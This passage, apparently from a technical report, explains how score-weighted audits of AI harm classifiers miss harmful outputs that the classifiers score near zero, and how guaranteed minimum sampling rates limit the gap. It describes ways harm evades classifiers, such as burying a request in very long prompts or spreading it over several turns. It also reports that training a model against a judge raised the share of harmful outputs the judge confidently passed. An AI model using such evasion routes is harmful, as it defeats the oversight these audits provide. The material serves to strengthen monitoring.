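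The effect of length depends on how the classifier combines evidence from different parts of a text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. A harmful request of 200 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only 1/4,500 of the tokens averaged, so the prompt scores almost the same as the harmless text would alone.

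These are the miss rates on short attack prompts, on attacks placed in very long prompts full of code, and on conversations that become harmful over several turns:

| Classifier | Short | Long | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
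| Probe that takes the highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns which ones should count most. It failed on long prompts until its training data included some. The probe that takes the highest-scoring window did well on long prompts without training on them, because harmless text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute the harmful part.

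These miss rates were measured at a fixed threshold, so they don't show how low the missed prompts scored. But for the averaging probe, the arithmetic suggests they scored about as low as harmless code. Kramár and colleagues tested prompts rather than outputs, but a long output with one harmful passage should cause the same problem for any classifier that averages.

### Harm visible only from the conversation or its context

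Suppose a model explains how to find someone's home address. This may be harmless if the user has lost touch with an old friend, but harmful if he said ten messages earlier that his former partner is hiding from him. A classifier that reads only the latest answer must give both cases the same score. If one such answer in 10,000 is harmful, the best score it can give is 0.0001. More training examples would not help, because the input lacks the information that separates the two cases.

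An auditor can find this kind of blind spot by checking what the classifier receives. Lee and colleagues, for instance, gave Jev one user prompt and one response and told it to evaluate only the response. A classifier used this way does not receive anything the user said earlier.

Giving the classifier the whole conversation only partly helps. Kramár and colleagues tested conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and became openly malicious over several turns. The window-based probe missed 26.25% of them, about three times its miss rate on short prompts, even though its training data included conversations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. These conversations ended in an explicit request, and one in which no single message is explicit would presumably be harder to catch.

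### Drift in what users ask for

A classifier that covered the traffic well when the developer trained it can later develop blind spots even if the classifier and the policy stay the same. Users find new purposes for a model, and the developer may sell it to a hospital or bank whose customers ask different questions. Sangfor had to adapt its guardrail to 15 new threat scenarios between April and June 2026, the first months after its release. Some users also disguise harmful requests, and they have reason to keep using wording that gets low scores.

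New categories can also raise scores. Sangfor's guardrail wrongly blocked 66.87% of the harmless cases on one unfamiliar kind of input. These false positives hurt users, but they don't hide failures from the audit.

The outputs can also drift when the developer trains the model against the classifier. If the classifier's score is part of the training reward, the model learns to avoid the harmful outputs that the classifier recognises, so those it misses make up a larger share of the remaining harmful outputs. To measure this, Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with Jev as the judge, used another classifier, Qwen3Guard, to identify harmful responses, and calculated the share of these that Jev scored below 0.07.

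When the reward was Jev's probability, that share rose from 14.3% to 18.1% in one run and from 12.5% to 32.1% in another, although the amount of harm in this low range fell. When the reward depended only on whether Jev's score was above or below 0.5, the amount also rose, from 2.41% to 3.93% of all responses to harmful prompts in one run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other.

The levels are probably too high. In two further runs with the probability reward, human annotators reviewed a sample of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged. They judged only 13.3% of them harmful. Even so, an auditor should ask whether the developer used the classifier, or one like it, to train the model. If so, the classifier's old test results probably understate the share of the model's current failures that receive low scores.

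### Why good calibration does not rule out a blind spot

Developers sometimes answer worries about low scores by showing that the classifier is well calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups outputs by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its actual failure rate, weighted by group size.

In the running example, the higher-scoring group is perfectly calibrated, since its score and its failure rate are both 8%. In the low-score region, the average score is 0.000001 and the failure rate is 200/990,000, or about 0.0002. The calibration error is therefore

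$$0.01 \times 0 + 0.99 \times (0.000202 - 0.000001) \approx 0.0002.$$

A calibration error of about 0.0002 in the low-score region looks excellent. Jev's error on WildGuardTest is about 70 times as large, at 0.014, and even that is low compared with 0.049 for Llama-Guard-3 and 0.056 for WildGuard. On a calibration chart 10 centimetres high, the point for the low-score region would be 0.02 millimetres too high.

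The auditor would also usually have too few labels to measure the gap. A random sample of 2,000 outputs from the low-score region contains no failures about two times in three. Log loss, which penalises confident errors much more heavily, would be a better measure, but only if the labelled data included the blind spot. Once labelled, the 200 failures would add about as much to the total log loss as all 10,000 higher-scoring outputs together.

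Perfect calibration would not ensure that the audit finds these failures. Suppose the classifier gave every output in the low-score region a score of 0.000202, exactly the true failure rate. About 400 of the 2,000 draws would then come from that region, instead of two or three. But only one in 4,950 outputs in the region is a failure, so the audit would still miss all of the failures there about 92% of the time. Calibrated scores imply the right number of failures in a group, but they may not distinguish those failures from the harmless outputs around them.

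The results for Jev are consistent with this. Between 1,060 and 1,297 of the test responses scored below 0.07, and 30 of these were harmful. That is 2% to 3%, about what calibrated scores between 0 and 0.07 would predict. Jev can therefore be well calibrated and still confidently pass one in nine harmful responses.

Studies in neighbouring fields have found the same thing. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of web-attack detection, reports Yixuan Liu's finding that a low average calibration error can hide attacks that a model confidently labels safe. *Lev-3B* (2026) describes a model for detecting anomalies in computer logs that labelled 2,105 anomalous sessions normal with at least 90% confidence, but only 84 normal sessions anomalous with that much confidence. The paper concludes that calibration alone does not address this. On the same logs, the errors of three commercial models were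 mostly false alarms, so an auditor should check the direction of a classifier's errors rather than assume it.

Calibration figures are more useful when the developer reports them separately for each harm type, language and length, because a gap in a small group then stands out. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a single pair of error rates for a whole dataset mixes easy cases with hard ones. But separate figures help only with groups that someone has thought to define and label.

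| Cause | Signs to look for before sampling | Outputs most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Harm type absent from the labels | Few or no labelled examples; reports from users or customers | Ordinary-sounding text about a harm unlike those in the training data |
| Policy changed after training | Rules newer than the training labels; definitions rewritten under old names | Outputs that the old policy allowed |
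| Unfamiliar language, format or length | Traffic with languages, tools or lengths that are rare in the training data | Records of new tools; long outputs with one harmful passage |
| Harm visible only in context | A classifier that receives a single output or turn | Answers that are harmful only because of something said earlier |
| Drift | New customers or uses; a model trained against the classifier | Outputs produced since the change |

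## Checking an audit design for near-zero probabilities

An auditor who suspects that a classifier scores some harmful outputs near zero can check whether a given audit would find them. Most of the checks need no labels, because the stored scores and the number of draws determine every sampling probability. The auditor can apply the checks to a plan or a finished report, as long as somebody kept the scores of the unsampled outputs.

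### Before sampling

The auditor should first check the smallest inclusion probability and the largest weight. In the running example, 10,000 outputs score 0.08, another 990,000 score 0.000001, and the auditor makes 2,000 draws. The smallest inclusion probability is then about 1 in 400,000, and the largest weight is about 400,000, far above the earlier limit of about 67 for a blind spot of 200 failures. The number of outputs over the limit also matters, because a dozen such outputs can hide at most a dozen failures. In the running example, 990,000 outputs are over the limit.

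Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove a more general condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. Applied to audits, the estimate approaches the true total as audits grow if and only if the weight of a randomly chosen failure, divided by the total number of failures, approaches zero. In the running example, this ratio is 0.005 for 800 of the failures and about 400 for the other 200. The reasoning in the proof suggests that a typical estimate recovers only the share of failures with small ratios, here 80%.

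Next, the auditor should calculate the expected number of draws in each score band, which is $n$ times the band's share of the total score $S$. Each band should cover a factor of ten, since bands of equal width would put nearly all unflagged outputs in one band. In the running example, the auditor should expect only 2.5 of the 2,000 draws to come from the low-score region.

Listing the bands also reveals outputs that the design skips by accident, such as those whose scores the logging software rounded to zero. Outputs with no score also need checking, because some designs give them the median score, which is only 0.000001 in the running example. If outputs lack scores because their format is new, the audit is then very unlikely to sample the outputs auditors know least about.

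The auditor can then suppose a blind spot and calculate the chance of missing all of it. Since $\pi$ is about $ns/S$, the earlier formula $e^{-k\pi}$ depends only on the sum of the failures' scores:

$$P(\text{none drawn}) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{S}\sum_{\text{blind spot}} s_i\right).$$

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one failure, the scores in the blind spot must add up to about $3S/n$, or 1.2 in the running example. This could be 120 failures scoring 0.01 or 1,200 scoring 0.001. At a score of 0.000001, it would take 1.2 million failures, which is more than the number of outputs. A sensible size to test is the number of failures that would change a decision, such as whether to delay a release. The scores to test can come from harmful outputs that the classifier is known to have missed.

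### Checks on the sampled weights

For a finished sample, Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, lists three diagnostics. In an audit, they work as follows:

- The weights should add up to about the population size.
- The effective sample size should be reasonably large. This is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of draws if all weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as a single weight dominates.
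- A few draws should not account for most of the sum of squares in the standard error.

In the running example, the first two depend almost entirely on how many draws happen to land in the low-score region:

| Draws from the low-score region | Share of audits | Sum of weights (should be 1,000,000) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 21% | 411,000 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 26% | 811,000 | 2.1 |
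| 3 | 21% | 1,211,000 | 3.1 |
| 4 or more | 24% | 1,612,000 or more | 4.1 or more |

The effective sample size is most misleading in the top row. In about 8% of audits, every sampled output scored 0.08, so all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 2,000, the highest possible value, even though the audit labelled nothing in 99% of the population. The sum of the weights shows the problem, since it is 10,000 instead of 1,000,000.

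But the sum of the weights can mislead too. In almost half of audits, two or three draws land in the low-score region and the weights add up to within about 21% of the population size, which an auditor might accept. The effective sample size is then only two or three, a clear warning, so the auditor needs to check both the sum and the effective sample size.

An effective sample size of two is a problem even if both heavy weights belong to harmless outputs, because those two outputs are the audit's only evidence about the other 990,000. As a matter of arithmetic, they add nothing to the estimate. Hesterberg says that, when estimating a small probability, it does not matter whether the weights add up correctly, because the estimate ignores the weights of non-events.

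The third diagnostic hardly ever helps here. Most of the sum of squares comes from about 160 failures with equal weights, so each contributes only about 0.6%. The diagnostic would give a warning if an audit drew a blind-spot failure, but that happens in only one audit in 2,000.

### Why observed weights are not enough

Hesterberg developed his methods while simulating winters for an electric utility that wanted to know how often it would run out of oil. A shortage could come from one extreme month or from several moderately bad ones. A simple design that made every month worse would seldom generate a winter with one extreme month and a surplus in the others, and the weights of such winters had no upper limit. He warns that this may be impossible to diagnose from the observed weights, because the simulation might not contain any winters of that kind. (His remedy was to draw part of the sample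 from the original distribution, which caps the weights.)

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found similar problems with two other diagnostics. One is the variance estimated from the sample. They prove that the estimated variance will probably fall below any given tolerance by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance, however badly the sampling distribution fits. The theorem matters mainly in principle, since their bound on that sample size is about $10^{303}$ for a tolerance of 0.1. But they also give a simple example in which the estimated error stays fairly small over a million draws while the actual error is large.

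They propose using the largest weight's share of the total instead, averaged over many simulated samples. If the average is below a threshold such as 0.01, they consider the sample large enough. They then give a case where this test fails too. One of a million items carries half of the total weight, and the rest share the other half equally. A uniform sample of 2,000 almost always misses the heavy item. All the observed weights are then equal, so the largest share is 0.0005, which is below the threshold, but the estimate is half the true value.

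An auditor is better placed than someone running a simulation because the auditor has a score for every output. In the example with the million items, a list of all the weights would show the heavy one. The auditor can also simulate thousands of samples from the stored scores without labelling anything. In the running example, the largest weight's share averages about 0.45 across samples, far above 0.01, although it is only 0.0005 in the 8% of samples that miss the low-score region.

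The same limit applies to tail diagnostics, which use the largest observed weights to judge how much larger the unobserved ones may be. The best-known diagnostic, from *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017), fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights in the sample. Its shape parameter, $k$, is higher when very large weights are more common. The weights have finite variance if $k$ is below 0.5, and the software should warn that the results are unreliable if the estimate of $k$ is above 0.7. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives a stricter threshold for small samples, $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$, where $S$ is the number of draws. The threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws and about 0.7 for 2,000.

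With 2,000 draws, the method fits the curve to the 134 largest weights. In the 8% of audits that draw nothing from the low-score region, all 134 are equal and there is no tail to fit. The method could help if scores fell gradually towards zero, because the sampled weights would then show how quickly large weights become rare. But it cannot detect a separate cluster of outputs with weights 80,000 times larger that the sample missed entirely. Smoothing cannot correct for the missing outputs either, because the method caps the smoothed weights at the largest one observed.

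### Re-estimating with a second score

Another check is to repeat the audit with a different classifier's scores and compare the estimates. If the second classifier gives higher scores to the failures in the first one's blind spot, the second estimate should be higher. But as the previous section showed, different classifiers often confidently miss the same failures, and two versions of the same classifier probably have even more misses in common.

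Comparing totals is also a weak test. Suppose a second classifier agrees with the first except that it gives a score of 0.08 to 1,250 outputs from the low-score region, 100 of which are failures. These outputs make up half of the blind spot. The first audit estimates about 800 failures with a standard error of 61, and the second estimates about 900 with a standard error of 68. The difference of 100 is 1.1 times its standard error, so about four out of five such comparisons would show no significant disagreement.

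Labelling the outputs on which the two scores disagree is much more effective. In this example, 8% of the 1,250 outputs with a low first score and a higher second score are failures. Labelling 100 of these outputs would turn up about eight failures, all from the blind spot.

### Planting known failures

An auditor can also collect outputs already known to be harmful, run them through the same scoring and logging software as ordinary traffic, and record the inclusion probability each would receive. This takes no new labels and can be done before or after sampling. It also catches software errors, such as rounding, that a description of the design would not reveal. The final estimate must exclude these outputs.

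Failures found by earlier score-weighted audits make a poor test set, since those audits probably found them because their scores were high. Better sources are user reports, outputs banned by a recent rule, translations of known failures, and harmful passages placed inside long outputs. The 30 harmful responses that Jev confidently passed would be a good test set for an audit based on Jev's scores.

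The auditor should look at the lowest inclusion probabilities as well as the average. Suppose that 40 of 50 planted failures score 0.08 and the other ten score 0.000001. The average inclusion probability is about 14%, but each of the ten has only a 1 in 400,000 chance of being sampled. If all ten are in the same language, or all break the same new rule, the auditor has found a probable blind spot. High inclusion probabilities for all 50 would be weaker evidence about the design, because the planted failures cover only kinds of failure that somebody already knew about.

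### Pinterest's daily audits

Pinterest runs a score-weighted audit every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which had been in use for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy, with a language model doing most of the labelling. The chance that a draw picks item $j$ is proportional to

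$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \varepsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is the item's number of views, $s_j$ is its risk score, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. In production both exponents are 1, so an item's chance is proportional to its views times its score plus $\varepsilon$. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median.

The constant keeps every item's chance of being sampled above zero, but that chance can still be very small. Dobi and colleagues recommend setting $\varepsilon$ below the smallest observed score. With $\gamma = 1$, a constant that small can at most double the weight $w_j$ of the lowest-scoring item. In the running example, the largest sampling weight would fall from about 400,000 to no lower than about 200,000.

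Using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. This greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but the auditor can't learn anything from it about violations with near-zero scores. In the running example, sampling by score raises the share of failures in the sample 80-fold and still misses a fifth of all failures.

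Dobi and colleagues also tested the score exponent $\gamma$ on a simulated population of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, with 10,000 draws per run. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 made the interval 46% narrower. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15% but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the draws. At 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a handful of extreme weights dominated every estimate. They advise using the smallest exponent that finds enough violations.

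The exponent matters even more when scores are very close to zero. In the running example, squaring the scores would raise the largest weight from 400,000 to 32 billion. Taking their square root would reduce that weight to about 1,900 and raise the chance of drawing a blind-spot failure from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 10.

A third simulation tested score drift, in which the classifier gradually gets worse at separating violations from harmless items. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the intervals widened by 27% under moderate drift and 63% under severe drift. The paper concludes that drift can show up as wider intervals rather than bias. The effective sample size barely changed, even rising slightly under severe drift, so Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found.

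That conclusion holds for the kind of drift simulated, which kept the violations' scores well spread. Even under severe drift, the violations' scores averaged 0.5. Under the published formula, only about one violation in 18,000 would score below 0.01, so the population of about 1,500 violations probably had none.

Suppose instead that 150 of those violations, with average numbers of views, scored zero or far below $\varepsilon$, which was one millionth in the simulation. The average score in the original simulated population is about 0.2, so the chance that a single draw picks any of the 150 is

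$$\frac{150 \times 0.000001}{300{,}000 \times 0.2} = 2.5 \times 10^{-9}.$$

With 10,000 draws per run, one of the failures with near-zero sampling probabilities would appear about once in 40,000 runs. Estimates from the other runs would be about 10% too low on average. These figures come from a calculation on the published simulation and are not evidence that Pinterest's live system has such a blind spot.

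Dobi and colleagues describe several safeguards. When they update the classifier used for sampling, they compare estimates based on the old and new scores, and optionally an estimate with $\gamma = 0$, which ignores the scores. So far, interval widths have changed modestly, but the estimates have not shifted. The system also flags estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations. If an alert follows, policy experts review the most influential violations. Human reviewers also check a random part of each day's sample to guard against labelling errors.

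The comparison with $\gamma = 0$ is the most useful of these checks for finding a blind spot. In the simulated population, 10,000 draws by views alone would include about five of the 150 zero-scoring violations, and fewer than 1% of runs would miss them all. The two estimated totals might still appear to agree, because a run by views alone finds only about 50 violations, which gives a standard error of about 14%. But an auditor who looked up the scores of those 50 would see that about five were near zero. Averaging the two estimates over many days would also reveal the gap. Pinterest has the data for this from its live system, where it compared the two designs over a year of daily runs to measure the increase in violations found.

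### Amazon's stratified importance sampling

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) proposes a design that relies less on the scores. It divides the population into groups, called strata, and gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, it samples in proportion to a power of the score. The method requires a positive sampling probability wherever errors may occur, but sets no minimum.

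Tests of the new design used six datasets with known labels. The largest had 342,035 predictions from an industrial classifier, 0.44% of them wrong. With 500 labels, random sampling had a mean squared error 6.3 times that of the new design, compared with 4.2 times for sampling by score alone and 2.6 times for strata alone. On a small breast cancer dataset, sampling by score did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random.

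Marsigli and Lopez de Haro concede that the design cannot guarantee an improvement when the scores are too badly mismatched with the real errors. Confidently missed failures are such a mismatch, and whether stratifying helps depends on how the auditor defines the strata. On the industrial dataset, the best results with 500 labels came from strata defined by predicted class and model version. In an audit of unflagged outputs, every output has the same predicted class, so only the model version can divide them. If each version also has the same mix of scores, sampling by score within each stratum leaves the low-score outputs with the same tiny probabilities as before.

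Stratifying by the scores themselves would help more. In the running example, the low-score region would receive 1,980 of the 2,000 labels, leaving 20 for the higher-scoring group, and the low-score region's weights would fall from 400,000 to 500. The audit would still miss all 200 blind-spot failures about two times in three, and the result would be about as precise as a uniform sample.

(The paper also gives an exact condition for when strata improve on sampling by score alone, but auditors should not use it as a check. Its proof uses the same weights for both designs, although stratifying changes them. By that condition, score-based strata would make the estimate in the running example worse, when they actually reduce its true standard error from about 8,950 to about 680.)

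Marsigli and Lopez de Haro suggest that when mismatch is severe, a design that updates its sampling probabilities from earlier labels might do better, though it would need stronger assumptions. These updates depend on the failures the audit has already found, so an audit that has never sampled a blind-spot failure provides no evidence for raising the probabilities in the blind spot.

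## Guaranteeing every output a minimum chance of selection

Auditors cannot learn from failures they never sample, so they have to decide beforehand how small an output's chance of selection may become. This minimum inclusion probability, which applies to every output whatever its score, is called a floor. The usual way to set a floor is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the sample uniformly and the rest by score. Hesterberg proposed defensive mixtures to make importance sampling safe when the sampling distribution might be a poor one.

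### How a defensive mixture works

Let $q_i = s_i/S$ be the draw probability under sampling by score, and let the uniform share $\lambda$ be the fraction of the label budget that goes to uniform draws. An output's draw probability is then

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda}{N} + (1-\lambda)\,q_i.$$

In the running example, 10,000 outputs score 0.08 and include 800 failures, while 990,000 score 0.000001 and include 200. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and 2,000 labels, the auditor draws 600 times uniformly from all the outputs and 1,400 times in proportion to score. The low-scoring outputs now receive about 596 draws on average instead of 2.5, and the weight of each falls from about 400,000 to 1,662.

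If the audit draws a blind-spot failure, the estimate rises from about 800 to about 2,460. That is too high, but an auditor would take it seriously, whereas the earlier estimate of 401,000 looked like a bug.

The weight must use the full $p_i$, even if the auditor knows which part of the design produced a draw. Weighting each draw by its chance within its own part is also unbiased, but Owen points out that this has higher variance. In the example, a low-score output from a score-based draw would again get a weight of about 400,000.

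### The bounds on weights and variance

Let $w_i = (1/N)/p_i$ be the relative weight of an output, which compares its draw probability under uniform sampling with its actual one. Because $p_i$ is at least $\lambda/N$,

$$w_i \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The ordinary weight is $N/n$ times as large, so it is at most $N/(n\lambda)$, or 1,667 in the example.

This cap also limits the variance. Let $\mu = \tau/N$ be the failure rate, and let $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$, so that a plain random sample of $n$ outputs estimates the rate with variance $\sigma^2/n$. For the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights, the variance in large samples is

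$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\mu)^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i-\mu)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

So the variance is at most $1/\lambda$ times that of a plain random sample. Hesterberg proves this for the Hájek estimator and for three others with more refined weight adjustments, whose large-sample variance is never greater than the Hájek estimator's.

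The bound does not quite hold for the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. Its variance for the rate is $\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i y_i^2 - \mu^2\right)$. Replacing every $w_i$ with $1/\lambda$, and using the fact that the average of $y_i^2$ is $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, gives the bound in Owen's slides:

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{1}{n\lambda}\left(\sigma^2 + (1-\lambda)\mu^2\right).$$

When failures are rare, the extra term hardly matters. In the example it adds 0.07%.

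At $\lambda = 0.3$, the standard error can therefore be at most about 1.83 times that of a plain random sample. The plain random sample's standard error is 707 failures, so the limit is 1,290. The actual standard error at this setting is 581, compared with 8,950 for sampling by score alone. It would come close to 1,290 only if nearly all the failures were in the low-score region.

The floor also makes other tools more reliable. It raises the effective sample size from usually between one and four to about 600. Without the floor, the Hájek estimator could give from a few hundred to 80,000 failures. With it, the estimator's standard error is 582, almost the same as that of the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator.

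### Why the auditor should fix the number of uniform draws

Hesterberg recommends making exactly $\lambda n$ uniform draws, rather than tossing a biased coin before each draw to decide whether to draw uniformly or by score. With a coin, the number of uniform draws in the example would usually be between 560 and 640.

This variation adds noise because the two kinds of draw give different estimates on average. With the mixture weights, the uniform draws alone would give an average estimate of 676 failures, and the score-based draws alone would give 1,139. A mix of 30% uniform and 70% score-based draws averages 1,000, but an audit with more than 70% score-based draws tends to overestimate the number of failures.

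*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) shows that fixing the numbers removes exactly this part of the variance and can never increase the total. In the example, fixing the numbers lowers the standard error for the 800 higher-scoring failures only from 73.3 to 72.4. But it takes no extra effort, and it ensures that the low-score region gets close to the planned number of labels.

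### Hesterberg's oil-inventory study

Hesterberg tested defensive mixtures on a simplified version of the electric utility's problem. The model simulates three winter months with random temperatures, demand, and hydroelectric and nuclear generation. The utility runs out of oil in about 0.3% of winters, so a plain simulation of 500 winters produces only one or two shortages.

He compared two designs, each with $\lambda = 0.5$, so half of the 500 simulated winters came from the ordinary distribution. The first design drew the other half from a single distribution that made conditions worse in every month. The second split that half among seven distributions, one for each combination of months in which bad conditions could cause a shortage. He ran each design 1,600 times and compared its variance with that of plain simulation. An efficiency of 10 means plain simulation would need ten times as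 many winters for the same precision.

| Quantity and estimator | One adverse distribution | Seven adverse distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shortage cost, plain weighted estimate | 26.3 | 212 |
| Probability of a shortage, plain weighted estimate | 12.3 | 55 |
| Expected total cost, plain weighted estimate | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Expected total cost, regression estimate | 3.19 | 2.89 |

Using half the budget on ordinary winters still allowed very large gains for rare events, and it protected the estimates of everyday quantities such as the average inventory. Without the mixture, the plain weighted estimate of these quantities would have been 3,000 times less efficient than plain simulation. The regression estimate, which adjusts for weights that do not add up correctly, would have been 20 times less efficient.

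An auditor should not expect gains as large as these in a blind spot. The increase from 26 to 212 came from knowing every combination of months that could cause a shortage and sampling each one heavily. The 250 ordinary winters would have contained fewer than one shortage on average, so uniform sampling limited the weights but did not find the rare events. But in an audit, the uniform draws may be the only ones that reach a blind spot.

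### What different uniform shares achieve

The table shows the running example with 2,000 labels. The upper bound is roughly the largest number of low-score failures that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none. The next section explains how to compute it.

| Uniform share $\lambda$ | Standard error for the 800 higher-scoring failures | 95% upper bound on low-score failures if the audit finds none | Chance of missing all 200 blind-spot failures |
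|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | no useful bound | 99.95% |
| 0.1 | 64 | about 14,800 | 96% |
| 0.3 | 73 | about 5,000 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 87 | about 3,000 | 82% |
| 1 | 632 | about 1,500 | 67% |

The first 200 uniform draws offer the best trade-off. They raise the standard error by only 3 and let the auditor rule out there being more than about 14,800 failures in a region where the audit previously provided almost no information. Going from a half-uniform to a fully uniform sample only halves that bound and makes the standard error seven times as large.

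But a floor does not make an audit likely to find a small blind spot, as the last column shows. At $\lambda = 0.3$, 89% of audits still miss all 200 failures. Those audits still give estimates near 800, and their usual interval of about 656 to 944 excludes the true total of 1,000. The auditor therefore has to report the upper bound as well as the interval.

Only one in 4,950 low-score outputs is a failure, so a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 14,800 low-score labels. (The same number appears in the table because the calculation is the same for 200 failures in the region as for 200 labels from it.) At 596 low-score labels per audit, that takes about 25 weekly audits, or nearly six months, assuming the blind spot persists that long. Over a full year, the chance of missing every blind-spot failure is about 0.2%, compared with 97% without a floor.

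### Choosing the uniform share

Hesterberg generally uses a $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and finds that results are not very sensitive to the choice as long as it is not near zero. He suggests a larger $\lambda$ when the sampling distribution may fit badly, when the analyst uses one sample for several estimates, or when the analyst uses the Hájek estimator. A smaller $\lambda$ suits cases where the analyst needs a precise estimate of the probability of a single rare event.

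One of his simulations shows the trade-off. He estimated the 1% probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, using 40 draws concentrated around that value. The mean squared error, in squared percentage points, was 2.475 for plain sampling, 0.068 without a floor, 0.075 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.13 with $\lambda = 0.5$. When he used the same draws to estimate the variable's mean, the error fell from 16.4 without a floor to 0.096 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.031 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

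Other advice favours a much smaller share. The lecture slides *Aula 4. Monte Carlo Integration II. Exercises* (2020) quote a textbook version that gives the main sampling distribution a share close to 1. The purpose there is to make an infinite variance finite, which any positive share of a suitable distribution can do. But an auditor also needs enough labels from uniformly sampled outputs to draw conclusions about the low-score region.

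So it makes sense to start from the smallest failure rate in that region that would change a decision, such as whether to retrain the classifier. Call this rate $r$. A 95% chance of finding at least one failure requires about $3/r$ low-score labels. If nearly all unflagged outputs have scores near zero, nearly all uniform draws land among them, and the share should be about

$$\lambda \approx \frac{3}{nr}.$$

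With 2,000 labels, a rate of 1% requires a uniform share of 0.15, a rate of 0.5% requires 0.3, and a rate of 0.15% requires the whole sample to be uniform. For lower rates, the formula gives a share above 1, which means the budget is too small for a single audit.

The auditor can then ask for more labels or spread the search over $K$ audits. Spreading the search divides the required share by $K$, so 52 weekly audits would each need a share of only about 0.14 for the 200 failures in the example. But the classifier may miss these failures for months before an audit finds one. If the formula gives less than 0.1, the auditor should probably still use 0.1, because the downside is so small.

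### Designs with more than two parts

An auditor may want to add other parts to the mixture, such as outputs drawn by a second classifier's score or from unfamiliar languages. Each addition leaves fewer labels for the existing parts. If one part would have been very precise on its own, mixing it with others can make the result much worse, and Owen notes that the defensive mixture's bound does not rule this out. The bound is relative to uniform sampling, not to sampling by score.

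Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, solve this with control variates, quantities whose true averages are known, so their sample averages can reveal an unbalanced sample. Suppose that part $j$ receives a share $\alpha_j$ of the draws and picks output $i$ with probability $q_{ji}$, so that $p_i = \sum_j \alpha_j q_{ji}$. The probabilities $q_{ji}$ add to 1 over all outputs, so the ratio $q_{ji}/p_i$ has an expected value of 1 on each draw. If its average in the sample is 1.05, the sample contains too many of the outputs that part $j$ favours.

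To correct for this, the auditor regresses $y_i/p_i$ on the values of $q_{ji}/p_i - 1$, leaving out one part because its values follow from the rest, and uses the intercept as the estimate. With the best possible regression coefficients, the variance satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \min_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n\alpha_j},$$

where $\sigma_j^2/n$ is the variance of an audit that makes all $n$ draws from part $j$. The estimate is therefore at least as precise as one based only on the draws from the best part, even if nobody knows which part that is. With shares of 0.3 and 0.7, the variance is at most 3.33 times that of uniform sampling and at most 1.43 times that of sampling by score, and the lower of these two limits applies. The auditor has to estimate the coefficients, but according to He and Owen the resulting bias is negligible in large samples.

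In the running example, the adjustment leaves the standard error at 581. It can correct for too many or too few draws from the low-score region, but most of the error comes from whether those draws include a failure. Hesterberg likewise found that regression adjustments do very little to improve estimates of small probabilities. Control variates are more useful as a safeguard when an auditor combines several scores of unknown quality.

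He and Owen also show that giving each part a minimum number of draws adds little variance. If there are $J$ parts and each must receive at least $k$ of the $n$ draws, the variance under the best allocation rises by at most a factor of $(1-k/n)/(1-Jk/n)$. For ten parts, 2,000 draws and a minimum of ten each, the increase is at most 4.7%.

Ten draws keep a part from disappearing but provide little evidence about it. If all ten outputs are harmless, the failure rate among the outputs that part samples from could still be as high as 26%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 60 labels per part, and variance can then increase by up to 39%.

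### Other kinds of floor

Adding a constant $c$ to every score is the same as using a defensive mixture with

$$\lambda = \frac{Nc}{S + Nc}.$$

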